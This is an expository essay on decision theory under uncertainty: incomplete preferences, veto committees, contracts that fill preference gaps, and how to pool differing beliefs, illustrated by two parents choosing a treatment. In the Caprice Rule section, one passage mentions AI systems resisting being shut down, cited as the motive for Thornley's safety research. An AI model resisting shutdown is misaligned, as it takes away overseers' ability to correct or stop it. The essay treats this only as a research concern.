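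If we are willing to ask people what they think, we can give the claim a more direct meaning: the parents would agree about what to do if they shared a belief, whatever it was. A conclusive test wouldn't show whether this is true, because on either description both parents would give the drug if they were certain the infection was bacterial. But suppose that, after seeing the clinic's records, both sincerely accept a probability of 0.6 that it is bacterial. On the first description, both will now give the drug. On the second, Ann will give it but Ben will still want to wait, because waiting is worth about 0.65 to him and the drug about 0.51. A constructivist may object that we have only the parents' word that they accept the same figure, but their word is evidence, and here it lets us predict what Ben will do.

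## Leaving the conflict as a missing preference, or completing it

Suppose the clinic has no records to show Ann and Ben, so she still puts the probability of a bacterial infection at 0.7 and he puts it at 0.2. Each parent has a preference, but they have only one child to treat, so we might ask what they prefer as a couple. One answer is that they have no preference between Drug and Wait. We could say the same of one person who takes both views of the infection seriously and can't choose between them. This means giving up completeness, Savage's requirement that an agent either prefers one of two acts or is indifferent. Critics reply that without a preference the couple loses something they both want, and that they would do better to settle on a ranking.

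### Preferring only what every belief supports

The economist Truman Bewley developed the first answer in a paper he circulated in 1986 and published much later. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, keeps the other standard axioms, drops completeness, and proves that the agent then has a set of beliefs where a classical agent has one. If C is the set and EUₚ is expected utility calculated with belief p, she prefers act f to act g exactly when

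EUₚ(f) > EUₚ(g) for every p in C

Her utility function is the same throughout. For Ann and Ben, C runs from 0.2 to 0.7. The beliefs in between make no difference, because Drug's advantage over Wait, 0.9p − 0.4, rises steadily with p, so if it is positive at both ends of the range, it is also positive in between. The couple therefore prefers one act to another exactly when both parents do, and we can treat them as a veto committee, which makes a change only if no member objects.

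Suppose the clinic offers a nightly call from a nurse to families who wait, and this raises the utility of both outcomes of Wait by 0.05. We call the improved option Wait-plus.

| | Bacterial | Viral | Expected, by Ann's belief | Expected, by Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Wait-plus | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Both parents prefer Wait-plus to Wait, but Ann still prefers Drug (0.71) to Wait-plus (0.53). If the couple had been indifferent between Drug and Wait, adding the nurse's calls would have made them prefer Wait-plus to Drug. It doesn't, so the couple has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one option. Wait would have to improve by more than 0.23 for Ann to prefer it to Drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between the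 army and the priesthood, who may have no preference even after the army raises its pay slightly.

Bewley wanted to explain why people disagree about joint decisions all the time but seldom bet with each other outside casinos and racetracks. If two classical agents have the same aims and information but choose differently, they must have different beliefs, so there are bets on the outcome that both would accept.

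In his theory they can disagree without betting. Suppose Ann's beliefs range from 0.4 to 0.8 and Ben's from 0.1 to 0.5. Both ranges include the treatment threshold of 4/9, so Ann may reasonably plan to give the drug and Ben to wait. But Ann will pay less than 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the infection is bacterial, and Ben will want more than 50 cents to sell her one. In general, two such people will bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest. The bookmaker who took 48 cents from the parents when each had a single belief could not do so now. Ben would pay less than 50 cents for the viral ticket, so the two tickets would bring in less than the $1 the bookmaker must pay out.

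### Gaps that come from tastes

A person can also lack a preference because she is unsure how to value the outcomes. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) study choices between lotteries with known probabilities and show that an agent who satisfies the usual axioms apart from completeness can be described by a set of utility functions. Suppose Ann is sure that the probability of a bacterial infection is 0.7 but can't decide whether side effects are as bad as she first thought or as bad as the child's grandmother thinks. Drug is better on her first view and Wait is better on the grandmother's, so Ann has no preference between them.

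*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls these two conditions indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. Bewley's model covers the first, and a model with one belief and several utility functions covers the second.

Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni have studied the joint case, in which the agent has a set of pairs, each made up of a belief and a utility function. The agent's choice can depend on which pairs the set contains. Each of the two gentlemen considering a duel favours it by his own belief and utilities, so they would fight if the set contained only those two pairs. But each thinks his opponent has only a 15% chance of winning, so combining one man's belief with the other's utilities gives the duel an expected utility of 0.15 − 5 × 0.85 = −4.1. They would not fight under a rule that required every such combination to favour the duel.

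### Choosing without a preference

The parents must do something even if they have no preference. Bewley adds an assumption, which he calls inertia, that the agent keeps to the status quo, meaning what she was already planning to do, unless she prefers a new alternative. So the parents wait if they were planning to wait when the doctor suggested the antibiotic, and give it if they were planning to give it when somebody suggested waiting.

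Inertia protects them from a money pump. If they had Wait-plus and chose at random whenever they lacked a preference, they might swap it for Drug, and later swap Drug for Wait. Both parents would then agree that they had lost the nurse's calls and gained nothing. With inertia, they refuse the first swap.

Bewley claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it. In his view, a rational person does the best she can for her own interests and values, and she does not fail at this when they leave a choice open. But inertia has the considerable drawback that two couples with the same beliefs and utilities will treat the same illness differently because their doctors happened to mention the options in a different order.

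The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that does not need a status quo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one of the agent's accepted ways of evaluating options. If the agent has a set of beliefs and one utility function, the rule permits any option that is best under at least one of those beliefs. Drug is best at 0.7 and Wait is best at 0.2, so the parents may choose either.

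Levi's rule is stricter than one that excludes an option only when the agent prefers some particular alternative to it. Suppose there is also a mild antibiotic with a utility of 0.6 whichever infection the child has. Ann prefers it to Wait and Ben prefers it to Drug, so the couple prefers neither Drug nor Wait to it, and the weaker rule would permit it. Levi's rule excludes it because it isn't best at any probability. Even at 4/9, where Drug and Wait are tied, each is worth 0.63, more than the antibiotic's 0.6.

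The parents also have a good reason to reject the mild antibiotic, since they could choose at random between the other two options. Choosing Drug with a 65% chance and Wait with a 35% chance is worth 0.625 on average if the infection is bacterial and 0.64 if it is viral. The mild antibiotic is worth only 0.6 in either case, so both parents prefer the random choice. Bewley counts random plans among the alternatives, so his theory excludes the mild antibiotic as well.

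However, Levi's rule does not by itself prevent the money pump. If the parents apply it to one swap at a time, they may exchange Wait-plus for Drug because Drug is best at 0.7, and then exchange Drug for Wait because Wait is best at 0.2. To avoid this, they would need to remember that they had given up Wait-plus.

Another approach uses the whole set of beliefs but ranks every act by its lowest expected utility under any belief in the set. This gives Drug 0.56, Wait-plus 0.53 and Wait 0.48, so the couple should give the drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this rule seems too pessimistic, and describes versions that also give some weight to the highest expected utility. In the parents' case, if they can't choose at random, the rule also has the odd result of ranking the mild antibiotic first, with 0.6. Neither parent thinks it is the best option, and it wouldn't be the best under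 any belief between theirs.

### Committees that can veto a change

In 2019 Wentworth described a similar case without using probabilities. He imagined an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but would always trade either for a pizza with both toppings. No utility function over pizzas captures this unwillingness to swap. A utility function could give the two pizzas equal value, but then a small payment would make the agent swap them.

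We can describe the agent as a committee of two, where one member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms. Either can veto a swap. Wentworth pointed out that if an agent has finitely many options and its preferences never run in a circle, some committee of this kind will fit them. Each member gives every option a number, and the agent prefers one option to another exactly when every member gives the first a higher number. One member could rank Drug, Wait and Wait-plus in Ann's order and the other in Ben's.

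Wentworth treated a missing preference as a wish to stay put, much as Bewley does with inertia. This helped him describe agents whose preferences depend on their history. In a market, for example, earlier trades determine who is rich now, which affects the trades the market as a whole will make next. When a reader asked what the pizza agent would choose if it had neither pizza yet, Wentworth replied that the preferences don't determine this, and that it depends on how the agent works inside.

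In the pizza example, the members' numbers could represent taste alone. For Ann and Ben, the numbers must be expected utilities, which change when a member learns something, so new information may remove a veto. Members who share a utility function also have less to disagree about. They give the same value to any act whose outcome is guaranteed, and none of them can object to an act that is better in every state. So they can have a gap between two acts only when neither is better in every state.

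It is also harder to prove that a suitable committee exists. Wentworth conjectured, but did not prove, that a committee of members with beliefs could represent any agent who faces uncertainty and does not waste resources. Bewley's theorem covers only the case in which the members share a utility function, and it assumes more than the absence of circular preferences. For instance, if the agent prefers f to g, she must also prefer a lottery between f and a third act to the same lottery with g in place of f.

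### The case for a contract

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees do well. In 2023 he and David Lorell argued that the members can gain by signing a contract that fills in the missing preferences.

Suppose the parents have chosen Wait, and the doctor offers to switch them to Drug, but Ben vetoes the switch. If they had accepted, the doctor would next have offered to replace Drug with Wait-plus. So the couple ends up with Wait when both would rather have had Wait-plus. They have missed a sure gain, though nobody has tricked them into a loss.

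If Ben allowed the first switch, Ann would veto the second, because she prefers Drug to Wait-plus. But they can sign a contract in which Ben gives up his veto over the first switch and Ann gives up hers over the second. They then end up with Wait-plus, which leaves each of them 0.05 better off than Wait.

Wentworth and Lorell also have an answer for members who don't know which offers they will get. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the doctor will put the child down for Wait and then offer Drug, and a 40% chance that he will put the child down for Drug and then offer Wait-plus. Without a contract, the parents would refuse either offer. Now suppose Ann agrees to accept Wait-plus, and Ben agrees to accept Drug with probability two thirds, decided by a random draw when they sign.

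| | Chance without the contract | Chance with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Drug | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wait-plus | 0 | 0.4 |

The chance that the child gets the antibiotic is the same as before. The contract only moves a 0.4 chance from Wait to Wait-plus, which both parents count as an expected gain of 0.02. This assumes that the parents learn nothing about the infection from the doctor's offers. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members will keep making such contracts until no remaining gap survives an improvement, and that a utility function can then represent the committee's preferences.

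If Ben's draw means he accepts, the couple ranks Wait-plus above Drug and Drug above Wait. A classical agent with the parents' utilities would have this ranking if her probability of a bacterial infection were between 4/9 and 1/2. So the parents now act as if they had a belief that neither has, such as 0.45, which happens to be the average of theirs. But a contract won't always correspond to a single belief. Wentworth and Lorell's argument produces a utility function over options. For one belief to fit the couple's preferences over all acts, the contract would also have to satisfy Savage's other axioms.

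Wentworth and Lorell point out some other gaps in their argument. The members look ahead when they sign the contract, but in the simple version they judge each later swap as if it were the last. If they disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find any probabilities that suit them both, although they might find a bet that does. This is a concern for Ann and Ben, since people who disagree about an infection may also disagree about what a doctor will do.

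### The Caprice Rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that an agent can avoid these losses without filling the gaps in its preferences. He was interested in such gaps because he thought they might help people build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, which would be harder if every capable agent had a reason to fill them. He proposed a rule for choosing, called the Caprice Rule after a similar one by the philosopher Brian Weatherson.

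Under this rule, an agent with no preference between two options may choose either, as long as it does not end up with something it likes less than what it could foresee getting another way. If it has turned down Wait-plus, it will not later accept Wait. If it has Wait and can see that accepting Drug will lead to an offer of Wait-plus, it will accept Drug. It has no preference between Drug and Wait-plus, so it may then choose either, and in both cases it avoids the loss without completing its preferences.

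This works better for one undecided person than for two parents. Someone who takes both beliefs seriously does not see ending up with Drug instead of Wait as a loss, but Ben sees it as a loss of 0.22. He has no reason to allow the first switch unless he can count on Ann to allow the second, so he still needs something like the contract.

Wentworth's main objection was that an agent rarely knows which offers it will get. The pizza agent deciding whether to accept anchovies usually can't tell whether anyone will offer to exchange them for something better, so the Caprice Rule may work less well in practice than in a diagram with two or three choices.

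Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the chance that the doctor will offer Wait-plus after Drug is c, and the couple would accept the offer. Switching to Drug then gives them Wait-plus with probability c and Drug otherwise. Ann prefers this lottery to Wait whatever c is. By Ben's belief, it is worth

0.83c + 0.56(1 − c) = 0.56 + 0.27c

This is more than 0.78 only if c is above about 0.81. If a second offer is that likely, both parents prefer to switch, and the Caprice Rule requires them to. If it is less likely, the couple has no preference between switching and staying, so staying is not a mistake by their own standards.

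One reader still objected that switching seems sometimes better and never worse. If the second offer comes, the couple gets Wait-plus, which is better than Wait. If it doesn't, they get Drug, which is not worse than Wait. Thornley replied that having no preference between two options does not make one at least as good as the other, and that the reader's principle would lead to circular preferences. The parents' numbers support Thornley. If c is one half, Ben expects to lose 0.22 half the time and gain 0.05 half the time, so he is right to object. When a preference is missing because beliefs conflict, some member always expects a loss from swapping one option for the other, and we can calculate whether the possible gain makes up for that loss.

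Thornley also argued that an agent who fails to foresee an offer has no reason to change its preferences, because it never finds out what it missed. He compared this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. Bewley had already shown with an example how much foresight matters. A woman will earn 5 next year, or 3 if the year is bad, and she puts the probability of a bad year somewhere between 1/6 and 1/3. She borrows 2 to spend now, which is the best amount if that probability is 1/3. Someone then offers her insurance that pays 2 in a bad year for every 1 she gives up in a good year. The insurance isn't worth buying if the probability is 1/6, so she refuses it. But if she had foreseen even a small chance of this offer, she could have borrowed slightly more and planned to insure the extra repayment. That plan is better under every belief in her range. Bewley admitted that ignoring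 such a possibility is not rational, and defended inertia here only by saying that nobody can imagine every offer in advance.

Neither side has settled the matter. Thornley accepted that a designer who looks ahead might give an agent complete preferences because the agent won't look ahead. He also admitted that an agent with gaps in its preferences has no obvious reason to keep them, since filling one in would not make it do anything it now disprefers. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, but he does not develop the point. For a couple like Ann and Ben, who can talk to each other and keep promises, the case for a contract seems strong when the offers are predictable but weak otherwise.

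### When evidence closes the gap

The parents may not need a contract if they can find out more about the infection. In Bewley's theory, an agent who learns something updates every belief in her set by Bayes' rule and then compares acts as before. Suppose Ann and Ben order the virus test and both accept the clinic's figures for its accuracy.

| | Ann's probability of bacterial | Ben's probability of bacterial | What both prefer |
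|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.7 | 0.2 | no shared preference |
| After a positive result | 0.2 | 0.03 | Wait |
| After a negative result | 0.93 | 0.59 | Drug |

After either result, Ann and Ben still disagree about how likely the infection is, but their probabilities are now on the same side of the threshold, so the preference between Drug and Wait is no longer missing. Both of their starting probabilities lie in the range where a test is worth doing, so neither would veto a free one, whatever the status quo.

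This affects what a contract should contain. If the parents had agreed on Monday to rank Drug above Wait, they would have to give the antibiotic even after a positive result, when both would rather wait. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by suggesting that members may need to commit to a policy rather than a fixed ranking. The parents could write down what to do after each result, or agree to act on a probability of 0.45 and update it on the result. A positive result would lower it to about 0.08, so they would wait.

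Evidence can also close some gaps that come from tastes, as it could between Ann and the grandmother. But members who share a complete utility function agree about every choice once they know the state, while members whose utilities differ may still disagree when they know everything about the options, just as people can want different toppings on a pizza.

Inconclusive evidence can also create a gap in shared preferences. Suppose two parents with the same utilities put the probability of a bacterial infection at 0.5 and 0.99, so both want to give the drug. They then notice a symptom that is twice as likely with a virus. The first parent's probability falls to 0.33, below the threshold for giving the drug, while the second's falls only to 0.98. Both updated correctly on the same evidence, but they no longer share a preference about the drug.

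## Combining people whose beliefs differ

Ann and Ben's contract made them act like one person who gives a bacterial infection a probability of 0.45, though neither believes that figure. They could get the same result without a contract by averaging their two probabilities and choosing the act with the higher expected utility under the average. A probability distribution that combines several people's beliefs is called a pooled belief. Pooling is simple when the parents share a utility function. If their utilities differ too, a group with a pooled belief must sometimes reject an option that every member prefers.

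### Averaging beliefs when utilities agree

Suppose we give Ann's expected utilities a weight of w and Ben's a weight of 1 − w, and choose the act with the highest weighted sum. Both parents use the same utility function u, so we can take it outside the bracket:

w · EU_Ann(f) + (1 − w) · EU_Ben(f) = Σₛ [w · p_Ann(s) + (1 − w) · p_Ben(s)] · u(f(s))

The right-hand side is the expected utility of f under the weighted average of the parents' beliefs. So averaging their evaluations of an act gives the same result as averaging their beliefs. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.45. Drug has expected utility 0.635 and Wait 0.630, so the parents give the antibiotic.

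A group that pools in this way never overrules its members when they all prefer the same act. It also has a single belief, so its preferences can't form a cycle as the board of directors' did. But the formula doesn't determine the weights, and the group prefers the drug only if Ann's weight is above about 0.49.

### Weights that move with the evidence

Equal weights should not stay equal once evidence arrives. Suppose the child develops a rash that appears in every bacterial infection and in no viral one. Ann had given the rash a probability of 0.7 and Ben 0.2. Updating the pooled belief by Bayes' rule multiplies each parent's weight by the probability that parent gave the rash. Ann's becomes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Both are now certain that the infection is bacterial, so the weights no longer affect that question. But if they disagree about which bacterium it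 is, Ann's opinion should count three and a half times as much as Ben's.

A positive virus test would instead give Ben more weight, since he gave that result a probability of 69% and Ann only 31.5%. After the test, Ann's probability of a bacterial infection would be about 0.2 and Ben's about 0.03. With the new weights, these average to 0.08, which is also what we get by updating the combined probability of 0.45 directly. Keeping the weights equal would give 0.11, which violates Bayes' rule.

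Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved a general result that also covers people with different utilities. Two people appoint an agent, such as a company or a robot, to make a series of decisions for them. A plan for the agent is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better for one person without being worse for the other, when each judges by his or her own belief and utilities. Critch and Russell show that a plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent always chooses the act that maximises

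w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂]

Here o is everything the agent has observed so far, and P₁(o) is the probability that the first person's prior gave to those observations. E₁[U₁] is the first person's expected utility under that person's updated belief. The person whose prior predicted the observations better therefore gains influence. If the two people started with the same belief, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and the weights never change. That special case is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

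In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each assigns a utility of 0 to no cake, 20 to half and 30 to all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, compared with 20 from splitting the cake equally.

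A robot that always gave Alice and Bob a weight of one half each would never follow the plan, because sharing has a weighted sum of 20 and giving one person everything has 15, whatever the colour. If the weights can shift, a red cake changes them to 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice everything then has a weighted sum of 13.5, and sharing has 10.

The plan is in effect a bet on the cake's colour. If Bob sees that the cake is red, he must accept getting none. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if people still honour them after losing. Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

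### When utilities differ as well

The Pareto principle says that a group should prefer one option to another if every member does. Economists call the principle "ex ante" when they apply it to acts before anyone knows the state. It conflicts with treating the group as a classical agent, even though it sounds hard to reject.

To see why, we can return to the weighted sum. Critch and Russell show that any Pareto-optimal choice maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, as long as the group may choose at random between plans. When two members have different utility functions, that sum is

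Σₛ [w₁ · p₁(s) · u₁(f(s)) + w₂ · p₂(s) · u₂(f(s))]

We can no longer factor out a single u. In each state, a member's utility counts in proportion to the probability they gave that state, so the members' relative weights change from state to state.

Suppose Ann is paired with the child's grandmother, who has Ben's probability of 0.2 and her own dislike of side effects. If they start with equal weights, Ann's utilities get a weight of 0.35 and the grandmother's 0.10 when the infection is bacterial. When it is viral, the weights are 0.15 and 0.40. The grandmother rates any outcome with side effects 0.3 lower than Ann does, so the pair's rating would be lower than Ann's by about 0.07 if the infection is bacterial and about 0.22 if it is viral. A classical agent with a state-independent utility function can't rate the same side effects differently depending on the infection.

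Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility theorem about this conflict in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved one for Savage's framework in 1995. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) summarises Mongin's result as showing that if the members and the group all maximise expected utility and the group obeys the ex ante Pareto principle, the group must have the same preferences as one of its members, unless all the members share a belief or all share a utility function.

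These exceptions follow from the formula. If the members share a utility function, u factors out, as it did for Ann and Ben. If they share a belief, p factors out instead, leaving a weighted sum of utilities. If one person decides, everyone else's weight is zero. Otherwise the group has to give up either the Pareto principle or the standards of a classical agent. According to Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), most writers would give up the Pareto principle.

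### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

The two gentlemen considering a duel show what is wrong with the ex ante Pareto principle. If each is 85% sure of winning, he values a duel at 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 and no duel at 0, so each prefers to fight. The principle then implies that the pair should prefer to fight.

But one of them will die whoever wins, so the average of their utilities for a duel is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 in either state. A group that averaged utilities would reject the duel whatever it believed about their chances. Under the Pareto principle, the group accepts the duel because the shifting weights give the winner's utility more weight in either state. If the first man wins, his utility has a weight of 0.85 and the dead man's has only 0.15, because the dead man had thought this state unlikely. If the second man wins, the weights are reversed.

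Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that the duel should not take place, only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify it. They propose a restricted Pareto condition. They call an act a lottery if all members agree on the probability of each of its outcomes. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its belief is a weighted average of their beliefs. (Ruling out negative weights takes further conditions.)

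The result about beliefs is surprising because the condition applies only where the members already agree. The proof starts with an event that every member gives a probability of one half. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't. The group must therefore be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues show that the group's probability for every other event must then be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with the same weights for every event. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Brandl adds conditions that make them equal, once each person's utilities are scaled to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

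The statistician Howard Raiffa noticed in 1968 that every expert on a panel might prefer one option while another had the higher expected utility when calculated from the panel's average utilities and average probabilities. He thought the averages were the better guide.

Mongin argues, without relying on the impossibility theorem, that someone judging for society needs reasons, and that a preference is not a reason by itself. If society's reasons have to come from its members, and the members' reasons contradict each other, then their agreement gives society no reason to choose what they agree on, and no reason to choose the opposite.

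Mongin imagines a poor country with strong traditions that might build a bridge to a rich, modern neighbour. Some citizens want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep it and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that this agreement is not a good enough reason for an international organisation to fund it.

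Suppose one person prefers outcome x to y, another prefers y to x, and their beliefs differ. In Savage's framework, there will then be some event that the first thinks more likely than not and the second thinks less likely than not. Both will want an act that yields x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, because each thinks the outcome they prefer is the more likely one.

Mongin goes further and applies the argument to a case without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants the first result and dislikes the second, while the other has the opposite tastes. Both may still support the bridge because each cares more about the result it likes. Mongin thinks society should not endorse this agreement either. This conclusion is harder to accept, since nobody is mistaken and each group gets something it values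 more than what it gives up, as in an ordinary bargain. The case against the duel seems stronger because at least one man must be wrong about his chances.

### The case for respecting what everyone prefers

Some economists disagree with critics of trade based on differing beliefs and would leave people free to make such trades. The finance economist Darrell Duffie has challenged proposals to restrict speculation driven by differing beliefs. The simplest defence is that Alice and Bob both want the bet on the cake, are risking only their own shares, and know that they disagree. An official who stopped them would be replacing their judgement of what is good for them with someone else's.

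The official may not know the right probability either. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) criticize such trades in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, but they admit that they know no objective way to measure the chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel next year. They can still say that two traders who put that chance at 2/3 and 1/3 can't both be right. Defenders of these trades can answer that the traders accepted the risk of being wrong, and that speculators have a reason to find out the facts because they may profit from knowing them.

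People may also refuse to cooperate if they can't act on their own beliefs. Critch and Russell worry about two countries that could jointly own a powerful AI system. If the joint plan ignores their different predictions, each country may prefer to build its own system, and they may end up in an arms race.

Some economists, such as Peter Hammond, reject the ex ante principle but keep an "ex post" version, which applies only to final outcomes. The philosopher John Broome and others object that the outcomes in a decision table are never really final. In Jeffrey's theory, for example, the value Ann gives to a quick recovery with side effects is an average that depends on how likely she thinks a rash is. If people can agree about such an outcome for contradictory reasons, it isn't clear why society should respect their agreement about outcomes but not about acts. Mongin considers this a powerful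 criticism of the ex post view.

These replies work better for private bets than for decisions made on other people's behalf. Alice can do what she likes with her half of the cake, but two pension funds that bet against each other are risking their members' savings, and Gilboa and colleagues think the case for regulation is strongest there. A group deciding whether to build a bridge has to make one choice, so its members can't each act on their own beliefs.

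### Ruling out bets

Gilboa and colleagues (2013) propose a rule, no-betting Pareto dominance, that allows most trade but excludes pure bets. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is also some single belief under which all of them would prefer it.

The test doesn't require people to agree about the probabilities. Agnes, a computer scientist, has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million invested if it fails. She won't risk her own money, so she offers Barry half the profit if he invests. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 and he puts it at 0.3. By his estimate, he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million, so he agrees. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, since both would gain on average at any probability above 1/6.

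| Change | By each person's own belief | Shared beliefs under which all would prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to whoever guessed the colour, instead of sharing | 27 each, against 20 | none |
| A duel, instead of no duel | 0.10 each, against 0 | none |
| Barry invests in Agnes's company | both expect to gain | any chance of success above 1/6 |
| Ann and Ben move from Wait to Wait-plus | 0.05 better for each | all |

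For the cake, Alice would need the probability of red to be above 2/3, and Bob would need it below 1/3. For the duel, the first man's chance of winning would have to be both above 5/6 and below 1/6.

If people share a utility function, the test never overturns their agreement. Whenever Ann and Ben both prefer an act by their own beliefs, they would both still prefer it if Ben adopted Ann's belief. The kind of agreement that worries critics of the duel can therefore arise only when people differ in their utilities as well as their beliefs.

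A regulator could apply the test without knowing what anybody believes. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a shared belief under which everyone expects to gain exists exactly when every weighted average of the people's utilities would rise in at least one state. In the duel, the equally weighted average of the two men's utilities would be −2 in both states, so no shared belief could make both men want to fight. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that a regulator could fix suitable utility functions for institutions such as pension funds, then ask both sides of a large trade to produce a single belief under which both would expect to gain.

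The shared belief can be one that nobody holds, which is a weakness of the test. Suppose two people each have 2 units of money and can invest them together. The first investor gets back 3 in the first state, 0 in the second and 4 in the third, while the second investor gets back 0, 3 and 4. The first investor is certain of the first state, and the second investor is certain of the second state. Both think the third impossible, yet the investment passes the test because both would want it if the three states were equally likely. Almost any bet would pass if one added a far-fetched state in which everyone does very well. Gilboa and colleagues accept that their test therefore needs a carefully chosen list of states. They defend considering beliefs that neither person holds by arguing that if one person is wrong, both may be.

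Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong instead consider only the members' beliefs and averages of those beliefs. This rules out the joint investment, but it requires accepting whatever the members happen to agree on, including that the third state is impossible.

### Members with more than one belief

The impossibility theorems assume that each member has exactly one belief. There is more room for agreement if members have sets of beliefs and prefer an act only when every belief in the set supports it, as in Bewley's theory. Eric Danan and three co-authors studied this case in 2016. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) report in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that a group that obeys the Pareto principle must then add up its members' utilities and use only beliefs found in the set of every member whose utilities it counts.

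Suppose two relatives have different tastes. One relative's probabilities for a bacterial infection range from 0.4 to 0.8, and the other's range from 0.1 to 0.5. The group can respect both relatives if it uses only probabilities from 0.4 to 0.5. If the first relative's range started at 0.6, the ranges would not overlap, and the group would have to ignore one of the relatives.

Danan and his co-authors also considered a weaker principle, which applies only when the members agree about how good the relevant outcomes are. It allows the group to use any beliefs in the members' sets, or averages of them, so here the group could use any probabilities between 0.1 and 0.8.

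An overlap may not be enough if people find some beliefs more plausible than others. In Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, each belief p has a number c(p), which is zero for the most plausible beliefs and larger for less plausible ones. A person considers f at least as good as g if

EUₚ(f) + c(p) ≥ EUₚ(g) for every p

So a less plausible belief blocks the judgement only if it favours g by a wide margin. Nakamura proves that if members' tastes are diverse enough, a group that obeys the Pareto principle can avoid ignoring anyone only if all members share a most plausible belief. If one person finds a probability of 0.45 most plausible and another finds 0.46 most plausible, the group must ignore one of them, even if each also takes the other's figure seriously.

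Kurata and Nakamura studied how a group should treat members who withhold judgement. They considered the principle that if no member thinks one option is at least as good as another, the group shouldn't think so either. In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state, the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second. In the other state, these values are swapped. Both politicians give the first state a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

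At a probability of 0.8, the first politician expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so he can't say that the status quo is at least as good. The second can't either, because she expects 10 at a probability of 0.2. By the principle, the group can't say it either. But the average of their utilities for the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that averages utilities should prefer the status quo whatever it believes. The politicians' agreement is spurious even though they have the same set of beliefs, because each relies on a different belief within the set.

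Kurata and Nakamura therefore also restrict their principle to cases where tastes agree. The restricted principle requires that if we pick any one belief from each member's set, the group's set must contain some average of them. For example, if one member's range is 0.6 to 0.8 and the other's is 0.2 to 0.3, the group can't use 0.8 alone, because it must include something between 0.3 and 0.6.

### Averages that fit Bayes' rule

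Groups that return to single beliefs and average them still have the problem of shifting weights. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates it with another duel. The first man again values winning at 1 and dying at −5. The second, who is reckless, values winning at 1 and dying at 0. There are three possibilities, and both men prefer to fight.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Equal strength, but second man has a better weapon |
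|---|---|---|---|
| First man's belief | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's belief | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The average utility of a duel is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. Under the average belief, the duel's expected utility is −0.75, so the group is against it. Then everyone learns that the second man has no better weapon. If we update the average belief, the first man's chance of winning rises to 0.83 and the expected utility to about 0.08, so the group should be in favour. But if each man updates his own belief before we average them equally, the first man's chance is 0.72 and the expected utility is −0.19, so the group should still be against it. A group that averages its members' beliefs again after each piece of news can't carry out its own plans, and a bookmaker could exploit it.

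Dietrich's solution is a geometric average. For two people with equal weights, we multiply their probabilities for each state, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to one. We then get the same result whether we average before or after the news. He proves that if there are at least three states, a group that maximises expected utility and follows Bayes' rule must combine beliefs geometrically and still add up utilities. The proof also assumes continuity and a very weak Pareto condition, which applies only when the members have the same belief about everything.

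Critch and Russell's shifting weights solve the same problem. The first man had given the news a probability of 0.9 and the second had given it 0.3, so the first man's belief should now have three times the weight, which gives the correct 0.83. But the group has to remember what people predicted to use these weights, whereas Dietrich considers only rules that start from the members' present beliefs and utilities.

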